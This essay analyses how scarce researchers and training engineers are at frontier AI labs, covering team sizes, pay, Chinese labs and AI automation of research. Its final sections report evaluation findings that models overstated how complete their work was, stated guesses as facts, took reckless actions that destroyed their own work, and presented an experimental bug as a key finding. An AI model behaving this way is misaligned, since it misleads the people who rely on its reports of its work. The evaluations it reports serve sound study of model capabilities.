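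The rule would save nothing if all 64 chips shared equally fast links, so it might be pointless on different hardware. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, similarly says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek shaped its experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H800, and that TPUs struggle to run the result. He argues that designing the model, the kernels and the chips together turns separate twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take six or seven doublings that multiply in full. This seems optimistic given the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between improvements, though their experiments didn't include changes to chips.

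### How else could Chinese labs keep up?

Their results are striking for companies with so little compute. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of the best models from Google, Meta and xAI on the knowledge-work test. Two months earlier, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, a model with about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3. It beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

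GLM-5.3 is also a small natural experiment, because Z.ai kept the pretrained model from GLM-5.2, released in June, and extended only the post-training, with more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute. This required people who could build environments and run reinforcement learning at scale, but no new pretraining run and, as far as Z.ai has said, no new architecture.

Lambert thinks Z.ai is very good at this and probably gets more from each chip than OpenAI or Anthropic does. But he gives several other reasons for its results, and the largest is release timing. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while the American labs test theirs for months. If AI methods improve tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, they improve by a factor of 1.8 in three months. Comparing public models therefore makes Z.ai look better than it should, since its rivals very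 likely have better ones that they haven't released.

Z.ai can also concentrate on fewer uses. Its flagship models had handled only text, and it has fewer kinds of customer to satisfy. Lambert suspects that it cares slightly more about public benchmarks because they affect its share price. American data companies also sell to Chinese labs, which may be buying many of the same training environments as their American rivals.

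Lambert doesn't consider distillation a major factor, because a lab can't copy practice environments, or the infrastructure to run them, from another model's answers. That is fair, but a lab could build its own environments and still start from a model that had learned a great deal from a rival's output. Lambert himself mentions a recent method for extracting the reasoning of frontier models that Chinese labs could use on a large scale. Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap severalfold may still be right.

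Labs also benefit from each other's published ideas. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* shows how much of a smaller Z.ai model came from other labs. Of the model's 45 attention layers, 34 use a Moonshot design that summarises earlier text in a fixed-size memory. The other 11 combine two DeepSeek methods, and the way the layers pass information along also comes from DeepSeek. Only those 11 layers need a store that grows with the length of the text, so the growing stores take about a quarter of the memory they would if all 45 layers worked that way. Z.ai didn't have to invent any of these components, but its staff had to make them work together in one model and run fast.

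There may be a cultural reason too. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes labs where many core contributors are students and people focus on improving the model as a whole. Students with no reputation to defend might more easily accept that a favourite change doesn't belong in the final training recipe. This is plausible, but we can't tell from impressions of a visit how much it matters.

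### Is the organization more important than its stars?

Lambert concludes from the events of 2026 that "the organization can be more important than the best individuals". He admits he was tempted to think Google was finished. He writes that everyone knew Google still had enough talent and resources to build a competitive model, but forecasters couldn't make themselves believe it. If Anthropic keeps winning, he would credit its stable structure more than its early access to its own next model.

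Such a structure decides who gets compute, whose change goes into the recipe and when to stop arguing about it. In the simple formula from earlier, where progress depends on the numbers of researchers and training engineers, one could add a multiplier M:

P = M × R^a × T^b

If a + b = 1 and infighting halves M, a lab needs twice as many researchers and twice as many engineers to make the same progress. To people in the lab, this would feel like a shortage of both. Managers might respond by hiring, which helps only if the new hires don't make the infighting worse.

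But people usually judge an organization by its results. Lambert says Meta was right to tear down its old organization and xAI suffered from too much turnover "without a plan", yet both companies lost or removed a large share of their senior people. It is easy to see a plan at Meta now that the Muse models are good, but the same upheaval would probably look like chaos if they had failed.

Google is an even clearer warning, because Kan and colleagues used an organizational argument to predict the opposite of what happened. They wrote that Google's problem was "not Jeff Dean nor Noam Shazeer", but a slow, bureaucratic and timid culture that led it to sell computing power to competitors. They estimated that Anthropic would receive more than 20 percent of the TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. In July, they told clients that Meta and SpaceX were both likely to overtake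 Google by the end of the year. Both were ahead in August, but by mid-November only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model ranked above Google's Neon.

Kan and colleagues had also sketched the counterargument that the existing leaders were clearly not succeeding, so new ones might do better with a fresh start. They put the chance of that at basically zero. It may be what happened, although eight weeks is very little time for new management to change a model that was already in pretraining.

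Lambert has another explanation for Google's recovery, based on motivation rather than structure. He is fairly sure that being publicly written off hurt the Gemini team's pride and drove it to some of its best work in a long time. But it isn't obvious that the team needed more motivation. One of the engineers Nolan interviewed had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people were burning out.

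To test Lambert's idea properly, someone would have to rate how well labs are organized before seeing their next models. For now, the best evidence for it is probably the records of Meta and Google taken together. Meta had chips and excellent engineers but still produced a disappointing model. Google lost famous people and then produced an excellent one. Neither result makes sense if a lab's success depends mainly on how many outstanding individuals it has.

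### Would the same people win with someone else's code?

A thought experiment from June 2026, the "LLM World Cup", separates a lab's people from the code, data and tools they have accumulated. Suppose that two labs enter their staff as teams, each with the same number of chips. They play once with their own tools and once with each other's, and the judges score the models they produce:

| | With lab A's tools | With lab B's tools |
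|---|---|---|
| Lab A's staff | 100 | 60 |
| Lab B's staff | 80 | 50 |

Lab A's staff are only 20 to 25 percent better than the other team. The rest of the lead comes from lab A's tools, which improve either team's score by 60 to 67 percent. In practice, outsiders see only the 100 and the 50, so lab A's staff look twice as good. If the 60 and the 80 changed places, most of the lead would come from the people instead, but outsiders would see the same two results.

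Departures partly make up for the missing numbers. Google did well, at least for a few months, after losing some of its stars but keeping its tools. Founders of new labs, by contrast, have to leave the code behind. In a podcast transcript that Schneider and Hauser (2024) published as *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, the investor Alessio Fanelli gave two examples with different outcomes. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, but their models at the time were only about as good as GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. The founders of the French company Mistral had worked on Llama at Meta, and their model was better than Llama for its size.

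Jordan Schneider also asked his guests what a government could do if it stole GPT-4's parameters and read OpenAI's emails for a few months. Shawn Wang, Fanelli's co-host, replied that much of the knowledge is in the running infrastructure and in hard-won experience of managing large clusters, often specific to one company's setup. Fanelli added that a thief could copy a product but not the process that made it, and would soon fall behind again. He also thought some people at OpenAI might have unique ideas but be unable to use them because they lacked the rest of the system.

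Their examples are old, and the advantage of existing code has proved temporary. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and now has one of the two models ranked above Google's best. Free software and new generations of chips also keep eroding the advantage. The World Cup's result would therefore depend on its length. In six months, a team might do little more than learn to use what it was given, but in five years it could replace most of it.

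Discovery Loop is about to try a version of this in practice. Dean and Ghemawat built some of Google's most important systems and now have to start again without them. Kan and colleagues say the company is following the pattern of other researchers who left Google, raised billions and spent the money on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. If so, Dean will be working on Nvidia's hardware instead of the rival TPUs whose development he started. A competitive model within a year or two would be good evidence that people take the skill with them when they leave, but not proof, because the company would also have had so much money.

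## How many people does each answer make critical?

Discovery Loop has four famous founders, but training a competitive model will take many more people. Insiders' estimates of how many people could do such work range from about a dozen to hundreds of thousands, mostly because the insiders are counting different things.

### From a dozen to hundreds of thousands

Naveen Rao, then in charge of AI at the data company Databricks, endorsed one of the best-known figures. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and Rao said yes. He treated the people who build and manage infrastructure as a separate group, and said their numbers were growing while top researchers remained as hard to find as another LeBron James.

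In a CNBC interview in August 2025, Sam Altman said the companies making enormous offers were betting that a few algorithmic ideas remained before superintelligence and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could work them out. He himself thought far more people were capable of such work than most people assume, probably tens or hundreds of thousands (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). The larger number suited him, since Meta was trying to hire his staff and he would naturally want them to seem replaceable.

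Meta's Mark Zuckerberg usually talks about how many people one lab needs. In July 2025, he spoke of competing for "50 or 70" top researchers, as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. He wanted the smallest group who could "fit the whole thing in their head", according to a transcript on Readit.plus. By September, the core group at his new lab, called TBD Lab, reportedly had about 50 members. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying that one person who didn't pull their weight there had a "huge negative effect".

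In June 2026 Zuckerberg gave an even lower number, "a dozen or a couple dozen people", according to The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*. But he was discussing Biohub, the medical research organization he runs with his wife, so he may not have meant that two dozen people could build a frontier language model.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Rao's thousand researchers would fill 14 to 20 teams of the size Zuckerberg wanted in 2025, which is roughly how many companies were trying. Most of Altman's hundreds of thousands would be people who have never worked on a large model and would first have to learn how.

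### How big are the teams?

Team sizes are easier to determine. Nick Joseph had over 40 people working on pretraining at Anthropic when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in May 2024. He named people and time as the company's main bottlenecks, ahead of compute and data. Google's team was several times as large by December 2025. According to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pretraining for Gemini 3, said perhaps 150 to 200 people worked on it day to day, across data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation.

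Vlad Feinberg puts the number for Gemini 2.0 at five. A Chinese write-up of his interview with Peterman, Wallstreetcn's *40天不睡、5人死磕，DeepMind主管爆Gemini大战DeepSeek惨烈内幕*, describes five people keeping the training run going for 40 days, in shifts split between Silicon Valley and Paris. The headline says they didn't sleep for 40 days, but teams usually split shifts between places nine hours apart so that people can sleep. The five on duty relied on chips, compilers, data and storage systems that a great many other Google employees had built, so five is a poor estimate of how many people the model needed.

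It does suggest how few people can keep a training run going once everything else exists. Nathan Lambert similarly says in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that a lab can easily add people to collect data or write evaluations, but that it seems impossible to scale up the group that makes the final decisions about architecture and data. The core modelling teams at successful labs therefore stay small while the companies around them grow.

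Part of the reason is that the number of pairs of people who might need to talk to each other grows faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for Feinberg's five, 780 for a team of 40, and about 15,000 for a team of 175. Any two changes to a recipe can clash, so somebody has to know about both. Borgeaud handles this with what he calls a budget of complexity. His team often prefers a simpler version of an idea to the best-performing one, because every complication makes later changes harder. The person whose idea loses a little performance may well disagree, and someone needs the authority to overrule them. Lambert warns against putting a change into the final model just so that a colleague can have a contribution.

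### Doing it first and doing it again

GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on OpenAI's recorded discussion. (Business Insider took the remark to be about GPT-4.) In the same discussion, Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed that five to ten people at OpenAI could now retrain a model as good as GPT-4. Even if "hundreds" meant only 200, that is 20 to 40 times as many people, although GPT-4.5 was a much larger model.

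Most of the extra people are there because nobody yet knows which options work best. Suppose a recipe involves 20 choices with five serious options each, and one person needs two weeks to build and test an option. A team doing this for the first time must test 100 options, which would take 20 people ten weeks. A team that already knows the best option for each choice has only 20 to build, which would take four people ten weeks.

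The real numbers for Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2, are close to this. Lambert, who worked on it, says it had more than 20 authors, most of them researchers. From mid-July to late November 2024, they used 100 to 600 GPUs at a time and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, including hundreds of experimental models. He thinks two to four focused engineers could now apply the same methods. His general rule is that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

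A team going first may also have to build its own tools. Tootoonchian said in *GPT-4.5* that OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to make the run work across several. Preparation started about a year before the run and included several very large trial runs. A small team retraining GPT-4 today would inherit the results of that work.

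Competition makes the first team larger too, because a lab in a race can't test its options one after another. Extra staff can test 20 unrelated options at once, but they can't do much to speed up 20 experiments that each depend on the one before. Joseph said that some ideas take a day to try and others take months, and that building understanding is hard to divide among people, since each result determines which experiment makes sense next.

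Going second saves work for people who know what worked. Paino's five to ten people would be OpenAI's best for the job, and they would have its code and notes. As Epoch AI argues, a company further behind can learn a good deal from the leaders and skip much of the experimentation, but rumours and published papers are a poor substitute for those notes. MiniMax and Z.ai still used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

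So a lab needs far fewer people to reproduce its existing models than to build better ones. If all but the best ten people who worked on GPT-4.5 had retired afterwards, OpenAI could probably still have retrained models like GPT-4, but it would have had a much harder time building its next model.

### Author lists and famous names

People often measure the pool of AI talent by counting authors, which gives a number much too big for this purpose. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* counts 25,677 authors on the papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted for 2025. It reasonably calls them elite researchers, but the papers cover a broad range of research and few involve a frontier model. If Rao's thousand is right, no more than 4 percent of these authors could build a frontier model. The true share is probably lower, because many people who can build one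 work at companies that keep their best methods secret.

Author lists for a single model have the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who spent a week on one evaluation and someone who rescued the project in its worst month each get one line.

Counting famous names gives too low a number. When Zuckerberg announced his new lab in mid-2025, he named 11 recruits: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame (Jackson, 2025, *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*). Less than three months later, TBD Lab had about 50 members, so at least 39 of them hadn't been on the list.

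Engineers are especially easy to miss, since fame in this field comes mostly from papers. Rao described, without naming him, a man who had worked at his first company, Nervana, and was now at OpenAI. Rao called him arguably the best GPU programmer in the world and said that every answer from an OpenAI model ran through his code. Rao estimated that he had saved $4 billion, which looks high. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, so saving $4 billion in that year alone would have meant cutting the bill by more than two-thirds. Rao may have been counting several years, or he may have been exaggerating for emphasis.

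### What the labs advertise for

Job advertisements give a skewed view of demand. Denain and Hutcheson found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) that research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for designing its own chips were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and roughly 50 in research.

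The companies advertised for salespeople because they had something to sell, not because frontier progress depends on salespeople. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and that 20 openings could mean a large team or one that doesn't exist yet. Labs seldom find the researchers they want most through a careers page, and Zuckerberg, for example, recruited his personally.

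DeepSeek has been hiring a lot of engineers. The 17 jobs it advertised in March 2026 included a researcher on learning algorithms for agents, an expert in evaluating data and an infrastructure engineer, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026). In June, the company said it would at least double every department, and most of its vacancies were for engineers who could build software for agents, The Strategist reported. In September, it opened another 150 engineering posts for backend developers and people to build systems that supply agents with computing power on demand, according to Liu's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*.

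This is good evidence that DeepSeek wants more engineers, despite its reputation for having researchers who can do everything. It is weaker evidence that such engineers are rare, because a company that advertises for 150 people with two to ten years' experience presumably expects to find them.

### Why does high pay prove so little?

Salaries for ordinary jobs don't show which skill is scarcer, since the pay Anthropic advertised for a pretraining engineer is close to the $350,000 or so that its early-career researchers earn. For top hires, SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that Meta typically offered recruits to its new team $200 million over four years, 100 times as much as their peers got. That would put the peers at about $500,000 a year. There are no comparable public figures for infrastructure engineers alone, although SemiAnalysis says that some leaders in research and engineering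 at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars.

A person who gets 100 times the pay need not be 100 times as rare or as good, because pay also depends on how much money a person's work affects. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, so someone who made that compute 1 percent more productive would justify an offer of $50 million a year. Zuckerberg made a similar argument to The Information, calling the researchers' pay "quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centers. Seventy people at $200 million each would cost $14 billion, which is 7 percent of Meta's compute spending if it spends $200 billion, the low end of the "hundreds of billions" he talks about.

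Small differences in skill are worth a lot at this scale. If the second-best person for the job would have written code that cost 10 percent more to run, then Rao's programmer is worth an extra $180 million a year on a bill of $1.8 billion. But OpenAI would have managed with the second-best person, who is almost as good.

Labs also pay for evidence that a researcher is excellent. Suppose an excellent researcher saves a lab $100 million a year and an ordinary one saves nothing. The lab is 90 percent sure that a candidate who helped train a famous model is excellent, and 50 percent sure about an unknown candidate. It can rationally pay the first one $40 million a year more, even though half of the unknown candidates are just as good. Altman was complaining about roughly this when he said some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names".

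Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* adds that athletes often have long contracts, whereas rivals can hire AI researchers away at any time, so the bidding never stops. A recruit may also bring knowledge of a competitor's methods, which stays valuable for about a year.

Still, the offers do show a shortage of people whose ability everyone already agrees on. If Meta could have found hundreds of people with equally convincing records, it wouldn't have paid anyone $200 million. But nobody knows how many others would do as well if they had the chance.

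### Four ways to count the critical pool

The team sizes and a few assumptions give rough estimates of how many people each view of scarcity makes critical. These estimates depend as much on the number of labs as on the number of people in each. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares firms from a list of ten: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Adding Meta makes 11. A stricter count would include only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had the three highest-ranked models in mid-November 2026.

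The estimate for people who originate ideas that labs adopt is Zuckerberg's dozen or two dozen, assuming that his figure applies to a language-model lab as well as to Biohub. The estimate for people who choose the recipe is five to ten. The lower figure is Feinberg's five, assuming that they had the main say, since his group devises recipes as well as looking after runs. The upper figure allows for post-training.

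The number of people who understand the whole system is the hardest to estimate. Joseph says "very few" do, which might mean four of his team of 40. The high estimate is 70, the size of Zuckerberg's ideal team, if everyone on it really can understand all of it. The estimate for specialists needed for a run is Borgeaud's 150 to 200, assuming every lab needs as many as Google does.

| Who counts as critical | People per lab | Three labs | Eleven labs | Time to train a replacement |
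|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originators of adopted ideas | 12–24 | 36–72 | 132–264 | unknown |
| Those who choose the recipe | 5–10 | 15–30 | 55–110 | about 5 years |
| Those who understand the whole system | 4–70 | 12–210 | 44–770 | 2–4 years |
| Specialists needed for a run | 150–200 | 450–600 | 1,650–2,200 | 9 months or more |

(One person can belong in all four rows, so adding them up would count some people several times.)

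If the scarce skill is choosing the recipe, tens of people are critical, or about a hundred at most. If it is originating ideas, the number is in the tens at the three leading labs and one or two hundred across all 11. If it is understanding the whole system, the number could be in the tens or hundreds, depending on whether Joseph or Zuckerberg has the better idea of what a good team looks like. The number reaches the thousands only if the scarce people are specialists and the smaller labs are counted.

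Even that last figure is probably too high, because most of the other eight labs have much less compute than Google and may manage with smaller teams. If those eight need half as many specialists each, the total falls to between 1,050 and 1,400. This is close to Rao's thousand, but it is based on Borgeaud's team, which includes the infrastructure people whom Rao left out.

A bigger problem is that the bottom row counts everyone who does the work, while the critical pool includes only people a lab couldn't soon replace. If a lab could replace four out of five of these specialists within six months, by reassigning its own staff or hiring, 30 to 40 people per lab would be critical, or 90 to 120 in the three leading labs and 330 to 440 in all 11. If it could replace 19 out of 20, fewer than a dozen per lab would be critical, and the leading labs would depend on more originators than specialists.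 Nobody has published the real share. So even if training engineering is the scarce skill, the critical pool could be a few dozen people or several hundred, and headcounts alone can't narrow that down.

The originators need a discount as well, since somebody else might have had the same idea. Suppose that 200 people in the world could each find a particular idea, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of finding it in a given year. Someone will find it after about a year on average. Without ten of those people, the average wait grows by only 19 days. But if only ten people could ever find it, and each has a 10 percent chance per year, losing five of them adds a whole year. The difference lies in how many people would have had the idea eventually, and the name on the paper reveals nothing about that. (Sutskever's guess that deep learning would have come about a year later without its pioneers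 implies that there were quite a few.)

Sharing ideas lowers the count further. If one of the eleven labs publishes an idea, the other ten don't need their own people to come up with it. Z.ai, for example, uses attention designs from Moonshot and DeepSeek. Each lab still needs its own people to choose a recipe and keep the cluster running, because that work has to be done where the model is.

### How long does a replacement take?

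The training times in the table are rough too. The nine months for a specialist is how long Greg Brockman needed to become a machine-learning practitioner, and he was already an exceptional programmer. The time for the whole system is based on the assumption that someone has to follow one or two big projects from start to finish, and OpenAI spent about two years on GPT-4.5. The five years for choosing a recipe is about the length of a doctorate, which is when, according to Feinberg, many people develop research taste. Nobody seems to know how to train an originator on purpose.

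American labs require new staff to have a minimum of 5.5 years' experience on average, and Chinese labs 1.6, according to Wu and colleagues. Almost 20 percent of the Chinese labs' open engineering jobs are for students and new graduates. The Chinese labs have still stayed close to the frontier, which suggests that a bright beginner can become useful faster than the American job advertisements imply.

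The gap somewhat exaggerates the difference. Wu and colleagues counted advertisements that mentioned no experience as asking for zero years, and among those that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. The Chinese government also urges universities to treat campus recruitment as the main way for graduates to find work. And a lab that is catching up has more problems with partly known answers to give beginners than a leading lab does. DeepSeek may be starting to run short of such problems, since its latest advertisements ask for experienced people.

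Hiring an experienced person should be quicker than training a beginner, but that person may not be free to start right away. FutureSearch expects garden leave, a period in which departing employees can't start at a competitor, to delay senior hires from Google DeepMind by six to 12 months. Other moves are almost instant. Fortune reported that the researcher Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta's new lab.

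A move like that solves OpenAI's problem but leaves Meta with the same one. Poaching adds nobody to the field as a whole, so total capacity depends on how fast newcomers learn. A person can also be critical to a lab without being critical to frontier progress, if their next employer can use their skills just as well.

Learning time affects how well a team works even when no single departure matters. Take a pretraining team of 175 people, of whom 20 percent leave every year. If each replacement needs 18 months to become fully useful, then at any moment about

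175 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 53

people are still learning, or 30 percent of the team. If three months is enough, the number is nine. The learners also take up the time of the people who understand the system best, who are often the same people deciding what goes into the next model. A lab can shorten the learning period by writing down what it knows and giving newcomers some chips to practise on, but those chips have to come out of somebody's experiments.

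## Is AI making either skill less scarce?

If a lab could use an AI system in place of a partly trained specialist, it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to learn. Labs have started to do some of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents, AI systems that write and run code with limited supervision. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization.

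Training engineering looks easier to hand over to AI than research, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt and much engineering work yields one quickly. A program can compile a new kernel, compare its output with the old kernel's and time it. If that takes five minutes, one chip can score 288 attempts a day. Engineers can see a change in utilization within minutes, and a small model's loss within hours. A research direction can take years to judge. OpenAI's work on reasoning produced one result in four years, and nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

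How quickly work can be checked doesn't depend only on whether it is engineering or research, though. Pretraining innovations are mostly research, yet Lambert considers them, along with research that makes finished models cheaper to run, far easier to verify than the average AI research problem. Some engineering is also hard to check, because silent data corruption can damage a model without visibly changing its loss.

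### Faster code

Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated research and engineering tasks. One was to make a kernel run faster. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a best speedup of 399 times for Mythos Preview, compared with 252 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 190 for the later Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also beat the top human performance on every task in the set.

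The newer Opus did worse than the older one, so a single best result is probably a noisy measure. It is also a poor guide to how much a lab would save. Kernels in serious use have far less room for improvement than this, so the task's starting code must have been extremely slow.

In another task, the model has to speed up the training of a small AI model. Claude Mythos 5 made the training 69.61 times faster, according to Data Science Dojo. By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tests on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of the tests, so the results no longer helped Anthropic decide how close a model was to replacing the company's staff.

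METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, found similar strength using a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on this test, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Entrants in the public competition can win with a better optimizer as well as with faster code, so a good result there doesn't measure engineering skill alone.

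A broader benchmark is less informative here. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall even though they rated it bad at software engineering, which a training team needs every day. The fields also average only about 19 tasks each.

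### Could a model look after a live run?

None of these tests puts a model in charge of a cluster. The closest is probably CoBench, which Anthropic built from its own past problems. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before engineers solved a problem, and has to find the cause. Another model compares the answer with what the engineers found.

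Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and perhaps much more. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, so the company suspects that Mythos 5.1 scored lower partly because its investigations were shorter.

Even a high score on CoBench would leave a lot untested. Someone has already decided that each case is a real problem, whereas the GPT-4.5 team had to decide that for itself. The test includes only problems that engineers solved. A wrong answer on the test has no consequences, but during a training run it could lead people to spend days investigating a healthy machine.

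A proper test would be expensive. At the failure rate of Llama 3's training, 100 unexpected interruptions would take 13 days on 16,384 chips, which would cost about $11 million at $2.25 per chip-hour. A person couldn't then handle the same 100 failures for comparison. A lab could break machines on purpose in a smaller cluster, but that would test the model on failures somebody had already thought of, which software can often handle anyway.

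OpenAI has some evidence from ordinary use. Since January, its researchers' use of agents has grown most noticeably for jobs that include monitoring runs and giving technical help. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This saves experts time, but the saving seems to come mostly from individual researchers' experiments, where a mistake does far less damage than on the main run. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

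The faults Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 help explain why people still step in. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims. It sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working. Reckless actions had become less common, but the largest group of those that remained involved the model destroying its own work. These faults would be a problem when deciding at night whether to restart 16,000 chips.

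Outsiders may also get less of this help than the labs do. At launch, Claude Fable 5 routed requests about developing frontier language models to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Data Science Dojo. If labs keep such restrictions, training engineering could become less scarce inside Anthropic while a newcomer still has to hire people to do it.

### Karpathy's 700 experiments

Small training experiments are also well suited to automation. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy gave a coding agent a small language model and let it change and test the training code on its own for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes cut a larger model's training time by 11 percent.

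That is a compute multiplier of about 1.12, a little below the 1.2 that Amodei says labs find regularly, but still impressive for two days without supervision. The test on the larger model matters more than the count of 20, because an agent that runs hundreds of experiments will find some improvements by luck. If chance made 3 percent of useless changes look helpful, 700 useless changes would produce about 21 false improvements. The test showed that at least some of Karpathy's improvements were real, but they might not help a frontier model, which is presumably far larger than the one he tested.

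*OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. The work he is automating is close to what Nick Joseph called "careful science of the basics", so part of research is as exposed to automation as kernel writing is. But Anthropic evidently wanted one of the best-known researchers in the world to automate it, so for now the effort is creating more work for pretraining experts.

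### Do the models have ideas worth pursuing?

Models have done worse in tests of more open-ended research. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its employees' own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch AI sets for its staff. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments.

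In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This is the difficulty Sutskever described in telling a bad idea from a bug, and an agent that confuses the two can produce false findings much faster than a person can.

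Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious drawback if a lab wants models to choose among model-written proposals.

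Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so the result may not carry over exactly to frontier labs. It also doesn't show that progress has stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, the same as its predecessor in October, but if the two rounds are comparable, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than Anthropic's previous best public model, released ten weeks earlier.

METR tested models on work closer to research on AI itself in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to judge. The staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On METR's earlier tasks, most of which had clearer answers, the length of task that models could complete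 had been doubling every four months.

Another problem is a lack of variety. When specialists tested Mythos 5.1 on biology, it reliably combined and extended published work but rarely produced anything they considered new. It tended to arrive at the same design however they worded the request, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem even when that framing was poor. Biology isn't machine learning, but these results bear on Sutskever's remark that extra copies of himself would each add less. If a lab ran a million copies of a model like this, they could all pursue roughly the same research.

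AI models can produce new ideas, at least when they have a specific statement to prove. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

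Choosing a direction in machine learning differs from this mainly in how a lab finds out that an idea is bad. Suppose a model produces 5,000 ideas and five of them are good. In mathematics, a proof checker would reject the bad ones and keep all five. In machine learning, small experiments that pass 80 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones, as in the earlier example, would leave four good ideas among about 500 bad ones. The ability to choose among ideas therefore becomes more valuable as models make ideas easier to produce.

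People also picked the conjecture, which had been famous for years, and everyone agreed that a proof would matter. Machine learning has no comparable list of agreed-upon important problems, and Sutskever and McGrew disagree about whether a fundamental idea is missing.

Writing a long proof does require something like research taste, because the model has to choose an approach well before there is anything to check. A model that learned to do this might also become good at choosing experiments. The most important unknown here is probably how far skill on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. METR's and Epoch AI's results suggest that not enough had carried over by November 2026.

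### Why doesn't more code mean more progress?

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel that a model may write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. Research and engineering still get stuck wherever the model has worse judgement than a person or can't check its own work well enough.

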